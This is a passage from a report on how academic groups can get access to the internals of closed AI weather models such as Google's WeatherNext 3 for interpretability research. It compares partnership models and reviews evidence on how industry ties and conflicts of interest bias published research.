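Lending the weights under a confidentiality agreement is far simpler, because the group can use its own cluster and any method it likes, and the lab doesn't have to run anything. The lab has to trust the university's security, though, and a weather model small enough to fit on a memory stick is easy to lose. Other researchers can't repeat the experiments unless the lab lends them the weights too, which weakens the published result. The agreement also has to settle what the group may publish, including whether it can share any sparse autoencoder it trains on the model.

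Researchers could also work on the lab's premises, where they would have the real model and could ask its designers when something didn't make sense, which might save weeks. The lab would have to provide computing, accounts and a supervisor, and visitors might learn about unrelated projects. A three-month visit would also be short for a study that could take nine months to a year, but a visitor who had already prepared the code on WeatherNext 2 could spend the visit on the parts that need the closed model.

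All of these routes assume that the lab or the university hosts the model. Bau suggests neutral hosts that don't compete with the companies involved, with NDIF as the first. This would stop the lab from watching the experiments, but the lab would have to hand its weights to a third party. A company that already refuses to lend its weights to a university might see little difference in lending them to a neutral host.

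### Why labs withhold internals

Google has commercial reasons to protect WeatherNext 3, which it uses in Search, Gemini, Maps and a weather service for developers. A rival that obtained the weights could offer similar forecasts without paying to develop or train the model. Rivals might also learn from research on the model's internals which parts of the design matter most, such as how it combines satellite images with conventional weather data.

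Researchers can reply that much of WeatherNext 3's design is already public. Google has published a technical paper, named the main sources of training data, and released the weights of WeatherNext 2, which belongs to the same family of networks. A rival could also train an imitation on WeatherNext 3's archived forecasts, whose licence allows reuse. Activations from one or two layers would probably give a rival little more. The commercial argument for withholding the weights is much stronger, since a rival could start using them immediately.

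Staff time is a stronger objection to giving access. The computing for a cyclone study is cheap, but someone has to adapt the model, review code, answer questions and fix the interface when it breaks. The people who know how to do this are probably the ones building the next model.

Bau argues that companies with closed models would benefit too, because developers will invest more in models they can inspect and control. That may be true of businesses that build products on language models, but it is less convincing for weather, where most customers only want accurate forecasts. A better offer to Google would be to help answer its own open question of how its cyclone model predicts a storm's strength.

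### Security arguments from language models

Labs also withhold language models because people could misuse them, and a lab can't take back weights after releasing them. Bau gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose published weights people used to make deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material. A weather model can't produce images like these or help someone write malware, so this reason mostly doesn't apply to it.

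Tampering is a more realistic concern. With gradients, an attacker could search for small changes in the starting conditions that would ruin the forecast of a particular storm. Hakim and Agrawal showed with Hurricane Fiona that small changes can redirect a storm in a model. But an attacker would also have to get false observations into the real forecasting system, and changes designed for one model may not work well in another, as Vonich and Hakim found with GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

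A lab could reasonably refuse access to gradients for a model that produces live public forecasts. This wouldn't affect the cyclone experiment, which only needs to read and change activations. If a lab objects on security grounds, researchers could ask which operation it is worried about.

The objections are much stronger for closed language models that forecast world events. The model that estimates the chance of a ceasefire often also writes software and answers questions about biology, so a group that asks for its activations is asking for access to all of those abilities.

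### The cyclone experiment by each route

| Route | What the group could do | What it would lose | Main cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived WeatherNext 3 forecasts | Measure errors in storm tracks and strength | The whole feature experiment | None beyond the existing service |
| Research interface | Train the SAE remotely, then change the feature | Any operation the lab hasn't approved | Building and maintaining the interface |
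| Code on the lab's machines | Run the full experiment | Speed and privacy | Reviewing code and results |
| Secure enclave | Run the agreed operations privately | Flexibility and easy debugging | Specialised engineering |
| Borrowed weights | Run the full experiment on its own cluster | Replication by other groups | Risk of losing control of the weights |
| Work on the premises | Run the full experiment with expert help | Time and some independence | Supervision, accounts and computing |
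| WeatherNext 2 | Run the full experiment and publish everything | Direct evidence about WeatherNext 3 | None |

WeatherNext 2 is the best place to start, but findings about it may not apply to WeatherNext 3. WeatherNext 3 takes in satellite images and, according to Google's diagram, produces cyclone tracks as a separate output. If Google trained it to produce those tracks, it may represent cyclones more explicitly than a model that only predicts weather on a grid. The group could compare both models' forecasts of the same storms, but similar errors wouldn't prove that the models had similar features.

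The group would also have to train a new SAE for WeatherNext 3. The Stanford SAE needed at least 20 years of weather, at four starting times a day. WeatherNext 3 can start every hour, so three years and four months of weather would provide as many starting times. That might be enough to train an SAE, but the data would cover far fewer storms, and consecutive hours would be very similar.

The most practical request is for Google to run the group's code on one layer of WeatherNext 3, after the group has finished the experiment on WeatherNext 2 and published the code. Google would need to return only the sparse autoencoder, the match between its features and known cyclones, and a few altered forecasts. The result would at least be about the closed model, though a researcher who noticed something unexpected would have to ask Google again to follow it up.

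### Signs that a remote study is going wrong

A lab can update a hosted model in the middle of a study without telling its users. Bau counts automatic updates as a safety benefit, since a host could respond quickly to newly discovered risks. They are a serious problem for an SAE study, because an SAE trained on the old version of the model would no longer fit the new one. A sudden rise in the SAE's reconstruction error on the same inputs is a strong sign that the model has changed.

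To catch a change in the weights early, a group can run a few fixed starting states on the first day and again every week, and compare the activations. These may not match exactly even if the weights stay the same, because numerical noise varies between processors. The group can repeat the first test several times, on different machines if possible, to learn how much variation is normal.

Changes are harder to detect from forecasts alone. WeatherNext 2 produces a random set of possible futures, and Google's instructions list no setting that fixes the random numbers. If individual forecasts at one place have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the averages of two separate sets of 64 has a standard error of

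$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{64} + \frac{1}{64}} \approx 0.18\,\sigma$$

A shift smaller than about a third of $\sigma$ could easily look like chance. Comparing many places and dates would reveal smaller changes.

Forecasts can also change when the weights don't. By default, WeatherNext 2 starts from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather, and ECMWF scheduled an upgrade of its forecasting system for 12 May 2026. Google warned in *Model deprecation* that the upgrade might make WeatherNext 2 less accurate, and mentioned a possible version 2.1 without giving a date. A group comparing storms from April and June could mistake the upgrade's effect for a seasonal pattern. In custom runs, it can avoid this by supplying starting data from a single consistent source such as ERA5. With archived forecasts, it has to analyse the periods before and after the upgrade separately.

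The documentation is also worth watching because Google's recommendations change. In an earlier version of its *Model deprecation* notice, Google told users of its older datasets to move to WeatherNext 2. By September, it recommended WeatherNext 3 to everyone, although the WeatherNext 2 data remained available. A group that still depended on the older data would be wise to save a copy then.

An interface can also distort an experiment, for example by rounding activations to save memory. Before changing any feature, the group should read the activations at the chosen layer, put them back unchanged, and compare the resulting forecast with a normal one that uses the same random numbers. If the two forecasts differ by more than the usual hardware noise, the group can't yet tell the effect of a small intervention from the effect of the interface.

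## Forms of partnership between labs and academic groups

A group that wants Google to run its code on WeatherNext 3 will need an agreement with the company. Companies and outside scientists already work together on forecasting models, under arrangements that differ in who pays, who holds the weights, what the partners may see, who publishes and what remains when the partnership ends. Most of these arrangements are meant to test or improve forecasts. Only one partnership below publicly gave an outside team access to a model's internals for interpretability, and it involved a biology model.

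### Testing a model and writing the paper together

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) tested Google's cyclone model, WeatherNext Cyclones, for more than a year before the public could download it. NHC forecasters were already seeing the model's live forecasts in June 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025). In July 2025, the centre's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), announced a formal agreement with Google.

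A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract between a US federal laboratory and an outside partner such as a company or university. NOAA can contribute staff, facilities, expertise and intellectual property to a CRADA, but no money. NOAA's *Partnerships Overview* explains that the partner may add funding. A pre-approved legal template speeds up the paperwork. According to NOAA's *Getting Started*, the parties can share patents and keep results confidential for up to five years, even if someone files a freedom of information request.

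Under this CRADA, as NOAA describes it, Google sends cyclone forecasts to the NHC in near real time and runs Weather Lab, a website that displays them. NOAA contributes data and its own models' output, and regularly evaluates Google's models. NOAA and Google jointly share the results with the public. In its announcement, NOAA mentions no payment in either direction and no access to weights or activations.

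If Google lent weights to the NHC, they would probably count as proprietary information. In a sample CRADA for the National Weather Service, NOAA defines this as confidential scientific, business or financial information that the partner developed entirely at private expense and then provided. An NHC scientist could therefore have the weights but be unable to share them with a university colleague.

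The partners published their results in *Nature* in August 2026. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, by Alet, Andersson and colleagues, has 32 authors. Twenty-two work at Google, nine work at the NHC, the UK Met Office or CIRA, an atmospheric research institute at Colorado State University, and one has a University of Waterloo affiliation. All four corresponding authors are at Google. Google also appears to pay to run the model, which uses 256 of the company's chips in parallel to expand each forecast to 1,000 possible futures.

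The outside partners' expertise shows most clearly in the evaluation. A CIRA team had tested the model before the 2025 hurricane season and found it at least comparable to the best operational models. For its main comparisons, the paper follows the NHC's procedure, which counts a forecast only if every model in the comparison predicted a storm at that time.

*Nature* also published the peer-review file for *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026). One referee objected that the NHC procedure favours cautious models, which miss many storms but forecast the rest well. The referees had less access to the model than the public has now. They received only part of the code, and the editor and four referees commented on this. One of them worried that the code would stay "confined within the NHC/DeepMind communities", which would hold back forecasting centres elsewhere.

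Google replied that referees could query its hosted model, and promised to release the code and weights after an internal review, once the journal accepted the paper. In the second round, the same referee ran a demonstration but pointed out that the network's architecture and weights were still missing. Another referee considered the code sufficient when combined with the public GraphCast code. Google released the weights on the day the paper appeared.

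This exchange may help explain why the weights of Google's weather models have so far become public by the time a journal publishes the research. But Google's reply also cited its earlier releases of GraphCast and GenCast as the standard to meet, so it may have planned the release anyway. Either way, the release was the partnership's most useful result for interpretability, because it let anyone study the activations of a model whose forecasts the partners had tested.

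Under another CRADA, NOAA gives the start-up Silurian AI hurricane observations and expertise, which Silurian uses to improve its own model, the Generative Forecast Transformer. The announcement doesn't mention NOAA having access to the model's internals. By contrast, a two-year CRADA between NOAA and the start-up Brightband aims to turn an archive of weather observations into an open dataset. NOAA's *TPO Newsroom* describes another CRADA, with Upstream Tech, to evaluate AI forecasts of water conditions. A CRADA doesn't guarantee an open model, so it helps for a group joining one to check the planned outputs.

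One party to a CRADA has to be a federal laboratory, so a university and a company can't sign one by themselves. However, NOAA allows more than one outside partner, so a university could propose a three-way agreement with Google and the NHC. Route Fifty's *NOAA Partners with Google to Boost Weather Forecasts with AI* (2020) reports that NOAA and Google have also used an "other transaction authority" agreement, which is exempt from many of the usual rules for government contracts. It covered work on using AI to get more out of NOAA's environmental data.

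### Testing a closed model for several years

After its work on the cyclone paper, the Met Office signed a multi-year agreement with Google to assess WeatherNext 3. It is testing the model in "experimental sandboxes" separate from its operational forecasts. The Met Office says in *Exploring future forecasting* that it wants to find out how useful the model could be to forecasters. Possible uses include forecasting for hilly and coastal areas, spotting early signs of intense rainfall, and forecasting wind and sunshine for energy companies.

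The Met Office doesn't say who pays, how long the agreement lasts or who decides what to publish. It also doesn't mention weights, activations or gradients. It could investigate all the uses it lists with forecasts alone, and Google already supplies WeatherNext 3 forecasts to other approved users, so it is unclear how much extra access the Met Office has.

An agreement lasting several years could still help researchers study how a model's errors change between seasons and perhaps between versions of the model. A university group interested in, say, sudden downpours could ask the Met Office to include such events in its tests. That would be easier than negotiating with Google directly, but the group would probably see only the results.

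Google also has a programme for individual researchers. In October 2026, it offered up to 200 European scientists direct access to WeatherNext and several biology and research tools, with $3 million in computing credits, according to CNA's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud to allow European researchers access to frontier models*. The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* reports that the European Commission chooses the participants. Applicants therefore don't have to persuade Google's own researchers.

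Neither report specifies whether "direct access" to WeatherNext means forecasts, hosted runs or something more. For interpretability, the credits may be more valuable than the access. If 200 people shared them equally, each would get $15,000. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would pay for 5,000 GPU-hours, about six times the generous 800-hour budget for a GraphCast feature study. A participant could use the credits to study WeatherNext 2, which has public weights.

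### Company money for an open model

Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, is also paying the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, to develop a climate model called NeuralGCM+. The three-year grant is worth about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026). Google Research provides technical support.

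At $3 per GPU-hour, the credits would buy 600,000 hours, about 28 times the chip-hours Google used to train GraphCast. Most academic groups studying an existing model would need far less computing time. Ai2 needs more because it is building a new model and expanding its climate team.

The project starts from Google's NeuralGCM, whose code and weights are already available, so it doesn't depend on special access to a closed model. Ai2 plans to connect NeuralGCM to models of the ocean and sea ice, improve its behaviour in a warmer climate, and make it easier for others to use. It intends to release the new models and the tools for training and adapting them, which would let outsiders keep working on the model after the grant ends.

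NeuralGCM's design could make it easier to interpret than GraphCast. Physical equations handle large-scale air movements, and a neural network handles smaller processes such as cloud formation and rainfall. In simplified form, the change in the atmosphere's state $X$ is

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = F_{\text{equations}}(X) + F_{\text{network}}(X)$$

Unlike GraphCast, this model has separate terms for the neural network and the equations, so a researcher can record each one. If the model produced too much rain over the south-western United States, for example, these records would help show whether the network's contribution was too large or the equations were bringing in too much moist air. The two parts affect each other over time, so they get harder to separate as the simulation goes on.

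Interpretability research could benefit from the project even though it isn't one of Ai2's three stated goals, especially if Ai2 saves copies of the model during training and includes them in the release. An academic group would do well to ask for this early, since nobody can recover a copy that Ai2 didn't save.

Google.org has also promised €2.25 million to the AIMSIR Centre at University College Dublin for a project with 560 weather stations in Irish schools, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google.org promises €2.25m to AIMSIR Centre and the Climate + Co-Centre*. The centre's director says it will publish all the data, station designs and code. The wider four-year initiative will use Google Earth AI, a collection that includes the WeatherNext models, but the announcement includes no promise of access to their internals. The money mainly pays for new observations, which could help researchers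 check local weather forecasts.

### Building a model with public institutions

The Met Office is also developing its own model, FastNet, with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Met Office's *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* describes the project as combining the two organisations' expertise. Both depend heavily on public money, and neither needs a technology company's permission to study the model.

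In this kind of project, the developers can run experiments during training, which isn't possible with a release of finished weights alone. They can save copies of the model throughout training, train two versions that differ in one respect, and record activations whenever they like. For example, they could find out when a cyclone feature first appears, and whether that happens before or after the cyclone forecasts improve. An academic group can suggest such experiments before training starts, when adding them costs relatively little.

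However, a publicly developed model doesn't necessarily have public weights. *Exploring future forecasting* mentions FastNet but doesn't say whether outsiders can download it. A university that joins a project like this should find out whether its researchers can keep using the model after they leave, and whether other groups can check their results.

The Met Office could also use one of its two AI projects to study the other. If WeatherNext 3 and FastNet made the same mistake in a forecast of heavy rain, researchers could look for the cause in FastNet, whose activations its developers can inspect. They would then have a hypothesis about WeatherNext 3, though they would still need Google to test it.

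### Working inside a lab

Researchers can also get access by joining a lab for a time. The cyclone paper provides a small piece of evidence for this, since it lists a University of Waterloo affiliation with the note "work done at Google DeepMind". That author contributed from inside the lab, while the other outside authors appear under their own institutions. The note doesn't include the author's position, who paid them or what they could see.

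Interpretability researchers have often relied on this kind of access, as Bucknall and Trager's sample of papers showed. People inside a lab may also be able to use internal tools and unfinished versions of a model, which don't come with downloaded weights.

WeatherNext Cyclones illustrates why access to unfinished versions of a model matters. Alet and colleagues trained it in six stages. The first two used only ERA5 weather data, and the third introduced records of real cyclones. Comparing the model's activations before and after the cyclone records were introduced could show whether they changed how it represents storms or mainly trained it to read out information it already had. Google DeepMind's announcement of the public release lists only finished models, so this comparison may require help from someone at the company or a very expensive retraining.

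One of the *Nature* referees raised a related point. The model's predictions of cyclone strength and size don't feed back into its forecast of the surrounding weather, so the referee asked why Google had trained the two parts together. Google tested versions with and without joint training, which can show whether joint training improves forecasts but not what it changes inside the network.

A placement usually ends with the contract, so the researcher may lose access to the model before responding to referees on their own paper. They may also find it hard to separate their work from the lab's. On the cyclone paper, for instance, the six authors credited with equal contribution are all at Google DeepMind.

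Professors sometimes hold a part-time position at a company alongside their university job. These positions can last longer than student placements, which gives the professor time to follow a model through several versions. The professor's university group doesn't automatically get the same access. For example, a professor who can inspect WeatherNext 3 at Google might be unable to show its activations to a doctoral student. The cyclone paper has no example of a professor with a joint post at Google, since its only author with two affiliations is at the NHC and CIRA.

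NOAA treats visiting-scientist agreements as separate from cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) in an administrative order (NOAA 1989, amended 2009). A university that wants a student to work at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) on a joint project may therefore need both kinds of agreement. The student would gain experience with forecasters and storm data, but would have access to the internals of Google's model only if the NHC had that access and could share it.

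### Bringing in an interpretability company

The clearest example of a partner opening its model for interpretability comes from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation whose Evo 2 model reads and generates DNA sequences. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained sparse autoencoders on several of the model's layers. It focused on layer 26 of 32 in the smaller version because that layer had the most interesting biological features at first inspection.

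Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reports features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, for common shapes in proteins, and for DNA that came from viruses. Goodfire compared its features with existing labels and calculated $F_1$ scores, as MacMillan and Ouellette did with cyclones. The team worked closely with Arc's scientists, who could help judge whether a pattern meant anything biologically.

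Goodfire used a slightly different kind of SAE from the one in the Stanford study. Instead of keeping the same number of features at every position, it takes a batch of $B$ positions together and keeps the strongest $kB$ features among them:

$$\left(f'_1, \ldots, f'_B\right) = \mathrm{TopK}_{kB}\left(f_1, \ldots, f_B\right)$$

where $f_i$ contains the feature strengths at position $i$, and $k$ is the average number kept per position. A complicated stretch of DNA can therefore use more features than a simple one. The same method might suit weather, because a mesh point inside a hurricane probably needs more description than one in calm air.

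Arc Institute is more confident than Goodfire that the features can control the model's output. Arc's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* says the SAE can control features to generate specific DNA sequences. Goodfire reports only early signs of success in steering the model to produce new protein structures, and says this is considerably harder than steering a language model. The evidence that the features match biological labels is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can control the output.

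Goodfire published these results as Arc announced the model, so it must have had access beforehand. Arc also released Evo 2's code, weights and training resources, according to Particle.news' *Evo 2, an Open DNA Foundation Model, Debuts in Nature*. Other researchers could then repeat Goodfire's work. Neither partner says in its description who paid or whether Arc could review the results before publication.

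This arrangement was probably easier for Arc than it would be for Google with WeatherNext 3. Arc was preparing to release its model, so it had little reason to hide the activations. As a scientific institute, it is also interested in any new biology the features might reveal. Google has an interest in understanding its cyclone forecasts, but it also sells access to its models.

Goodfire has invited other developers of scientific models to work with it. In 2025, it also announced partnerships in materials science and genomic medicine and a fellowship programme for interpretability researchers. A university weather group could contribute expertise in meteorology to a similar project while the company handled the SAEs. They would still need an open model or an owner willing to give them access to a closed one.

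### What the public terms allow

None of the public descriptions of Google's weather partnerships mentions access to a closed model's internals for interpretability. The signed agreements may allow more, but a group can't cite the announcements as a precedent. Goodfire's work with Arc is a precedent, though the model was about to become public.

| Partnership | Who pays | Who holds the weights | What partners may see | Who publishes | What remains |
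|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, NHC, CIRA and Met Office | No payment announced | Google, then everyone | Live and past forecasts | Joint authors, led by Google | Open weights and code |
| Met Office on WeatherNext 3 | Not announced | Google, as far as is known | The model's performance in a test environment | Not announced | Not announced |
| Google.org and Ai2 | Google.org | Ai2, for the new model | The full model | Ai2 | Open models and training tools, if Ai2 follows its plan |
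| Met Office and Turing | Mainly public institutions | The developers | The full model | The developers | A model the developers can keep studying |
| Placement at Google | Depends on the placement | Google | Whatever the lab permits | Usually joint authors | Papers, but often no further access |
| Goodfire and Arc | Not announced | Arc, then everyone | Activations | Both partners | Open weights and a tool for viewing features |

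The GraphCast feature studies did not require a partnership with Google, so MacMillan and Ouellette were free to publish their failed searches as well as their successful ones. Gu and Last could likewise question the Stanford findings without asking permission.

Partnerships can still lead to this kind of research if the lab eventually releases the model. The work with the NHC produced no published study of the cyclone model's activations, but it contributed to a better cyclone model that outsiders can now download. A university negotiating with a lab might get more from a promise to release the weights on a fixed date than from a few months of private access.

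### Matching the partnership to the question

Academic groups can study some questions without a partner. Google DeepMind says that even a version of its cyclone model with a 111-kilometre grid performs well, which makes the models' accuracy harder to explain. The company has invited researchers to help find the reason. A group could start with the public weights and approach Google once it has a result. It would have complete freedom over the experiments, but no help with undocumented parts of the model.

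Joint evaluation with a weather service is a good way to find out which storms a model gets wrong, because forecasters have reliable observations and know which errors affect warnings. The main argument against it is that the partners can study a model's accuracy well without learning anything about how it works.

A multi-year testing agreement is better for questions about change, such as whether a model's rainfall errors persist after an update. One season may contain too few extreme storms to tell. But the company could withdraw the model after the group has spent years building its research around it, and the public terms of the Met Office agreement don't rule this out.

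An open project with substantial funding suits groups that want to change how a model learns. Ai2's grant can pay for repeated training runs and staff to document the results, which few university groups could afford. But the funder's priorities influence the subject. A grant for climate projections won't necessarily pay for a year of work explaining hurricane forecasts, even if the model is completely open.

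Public co-development suits questions about how features form during training, because researchers can choose what to save as the model trains. It is a poor choice for explaining WeatherNext 3 specifically, because building another model takes a long time and the findings might apply only to the new model.

An interpretability company is most useful when a model's owner is willing to give others access but has nobody to study the model's activations. Goodfire already had sparse autoencoder methods from its work on language models and could adapt them to DNA models. A search for recognisable features may favour whatever is easiest to label, so the academic partner should choose some of the tests before seeing the features.

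A placement at Google currently looks like the most realistic option for studying questions that require access to WeatherNext 3's internals, because the weights would never leave the company. The biggest drawback is that other researchers couldn't check the findings until Google released the model, and the visitor might have left by then.

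## How conflicts of interest arise and what the evidence shows

A visitor who studied WeatherNext 3 at Google would have a conflict of interest, because they would depend on the company for the model, the computing and possibly a salary, while readers would expect an impartial account of how the model works. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) takes its definition of a conflict of interest from professional ethics: someone has to exercise judgement on another's behalf and has a separate interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. A researcher with a Google grant has a conflict even if their paper is perfectly accurate, so a count of company ties can't show how much research is biased.

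### How a tie can change a finding

Interpretability researchers make many judgement calls, such as which of several thousand features to examine, what to call them and how far to change them. A slight preference for the company at each step can add up to a biased conclusion, even if every number in the paper is correct.

Funding gives a group a reason to please the company that might pay for its next project. Suppose a lab funds a study of its cyclone model, and the group finds that amplifying one feature improves the model's pressure forecasts. A simple bias correction might do just as well, as Gu and Last found with GraphCast. Nobody requires the group to run that comparison, and the paper is more flattering without it.

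Computing credits can narrow a study before it starts, because the group can usually spend them only on the donor's platform. A group with credits for one company's hosted model may never run a competitor's model. Vonich and Hakim had to try Pangu-Weather as well to learn that much of the improvement in their heatwave forecast was specific to GraphCast.

Employees and shareholders have a personal stake in their company's reputation. When MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened GraphCast's cyclone feature by 50%, they got a physically impossible storm, and they reported it. A researcher who owned shares in the company that built GraphCast, or hoped to work there, could have stopped at a smaller change and shown only plausible storms, which would have looked to readers like ordinary caution.

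Writing a paper with the model's makers mostly affects the wording. An engineer who designed GraphCast's mesh might call the model's mesh-locked features a harmless side effect, while an outsider might call its dependence on one of those features a weakness. Their joint paper will probably use a description that both can accept.

Fear of losing access can affect a paper even if the company never threatens anyone. Hu and colleagues reported that Aurora sometimes predicted negative ozone values. A group that found the same fault in a closed model a month before its access came up for renewal might mention it in one line of the supplement, or put off publishing it.

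A lab that chooses which questions researchers study can mislead readers even if every paper is accurate. For example, it might approve five studies of how its model forecasts cyclone tracks, which the model does well, and reject one on extreme rainfall. Readers might then assume that researchers had found no problems in its other forecasts.

Selective publication is the most direct route to a biased picture. MacMillan and Ouellette found a feature for cyclones but no good one for atmospheric blocking. If a company had persuaded them to report only the features that looked physical, GraphCast would have seemed to organise the weather much as a meteorologist does. Leaving out failures can also create false findings. Suppose a group changes 20 features that have no real effect on storms and tests each one separately at the usual 5% significance level. The chance that at least one appears to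 matter is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A paper that described only the cyclone feature would look convincing. Researchers without company ties are also tempted to write that paper, because a cyclone feature is easier to publish than a failed search. If a company has a say over publication, both it and the researchers prefer to report the feature.

### Sponsored trials in medicine

Medicine offers the most direct evidence that sponsorship goes together with different results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from an organisation that assesses medical research, drew on 75 papers. Each had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The reviewers summarised the differences as risk ratios:

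$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{\text{share of sponsored studies with a favourable result}}{\text{share of other studies with a favourable result}}$$

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Their conclusions were also 17% less likely to agree with their results, so some of the bias probably entered when researchers wrote up their findings.

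Cochrane's reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias which standard assessments of a trial's quality can't explain. They found no difference in how sponsored and other studies assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, or keeping patients and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment.

The cause is unclear from the reviewers' figures. A company may mainly test drugs it already has good reason to think will work, which would produce more favourable results without any distortion. It may also compare its drug with a weak competitor. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harmful side effects and couldn't tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

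The mismatch between results and conclusions is the most relevant finding for interpretability. For example, researchers might find that a feature is active where air rises strongly and conclude that the model uses it to compute convection. That inference takes judgement, and careful researchers can disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient.

### Company ties in AI and technology research

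Research on AI has no equally direct comparison. Studies of company ties mostly count them, or check whether they are associated with certain topics, methods or citation rates.

In the newest of these studies, *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) analysed 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited any of 590 AI models. They used language models to extract funding from the acknowledgements and to classify how each paper used the AI model. They then compared the papers, adjusting for field, year, length, source of funding and company co-authors. Papers that acknowledged cloud or API credits from a company were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use a model with open weights. Among papers with no identified funding or company involvement, 82.4% used one. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were slightly more likely to use open weights,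 perhaps because a group can run any model on those machines.

The link between credits and closed models is fragile, though. It halved when Trišović and Sivaloganathan accounted for model size. Among the 61,689 papers with complete country information, it shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits. A group that already wants to study a closed model also has more reason to apply for credits, so the choice of model may come before the credits.

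In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for undisclosed industry ties in 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records to see whether each author had received funding from, worked for or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and counted only ties within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years for *Nature* and five for *Science*. They found ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

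These figures use a broad definition of a tie. A Google grant counts even if the paper is about Facebook, and the most common tie was collaboration with company staff. But public records miss many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public data had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

About a third of the academic editors also had a recent tie, as did 30% of the referees who had agreed to be named. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the support. In interpretability, few people can judge a study of a weather model's activations, so a lab that worked with a handful of groups could soon have ties to most of the likely referees.

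The study also found that ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the platforms' own role. This would suit companies that prefer to discuss their users' behaviour over their own designs. But the researchers couldn't tell whether company support had changed what anyone chose to study or companies had picked people who already studied convenient subjects, which would also skew the literature. The study didn't test whether papers with ties reached findings more favourable to the companies.

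Company-backed AI research also gets more attention. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) reports that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another. Better data and more computing power may explain the extra citations, but any bias in these papers would still reach more readers.

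| Study | Research or people examined | What counted as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 prominent social media papers | An author's recent funding, job or collaboration | 49% |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Papers at ten leading AI conferences, 2018–2022 | Company funding acknowledged in the paper | 10% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 papers on language processing, 2000–2024 | An author with a company affiliation | 28% |

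The percentages differ so much partly because the studies counted different things. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) is often quoted for its finding that 58% of academics in AI ethics looked to large technology companies for money. It counted past employment and funding for a researcher's graduate studies as financial relationships, so companies weren't necessarily paying 58% of the field at the time.

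In early 2025, Bosten and Kleinberg pointed out that the main association for language-processing research did not require authors to include a conflict-of-interest statement, although academic journals do. Readers of its conference papers could see who worked for a company, but might not learn about a grant or a consulting job.

### The Facebook and Instagram election study

Interpretability researchers who want to study a closed model are in much the same position as academics who study social media. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* points out that researchers in other industries can often generate their own data, but social media platforms have exclusive control of platform data. This lets a company decide which data to release and which academics to work with.

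In 2020, Meta agreed to let outside academics study Facebook and Instagram during the US presidential election. In some experiments, users stopped using a platform or saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the usual algorithmic order. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

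The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. Wagner found the research rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and argued that it shouldn't be a model for future collaborations. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Wagner about his reasons.

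To protect themselves, the academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say on methods and interpretation. But Meta paid for the study and kept the raw data. The academics could check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but they couldn't explore the data on their own computers. Meta could also refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it wouldn't let the academics design new features to test.

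They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta declined. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or Meta had held back. An interpretability group could have the same problem if it asked a lab for activations from layer 8 and nobody mentioned that the lab had saved copies of the model during training.

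Meta influenced the order of publication as well. It recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and its researchers had told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. There was also an innocent reason for this order, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. The first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. Wagner and *Science* both thought Meta's public statement went further than the papers justified.

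A later dispute concerned one of the experiments, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and compared the ordinary algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of what people saw in the algorithmic feed. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the feed during the experiment to limit false claims about voter fraud. The published paper hadn't reported these changes. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

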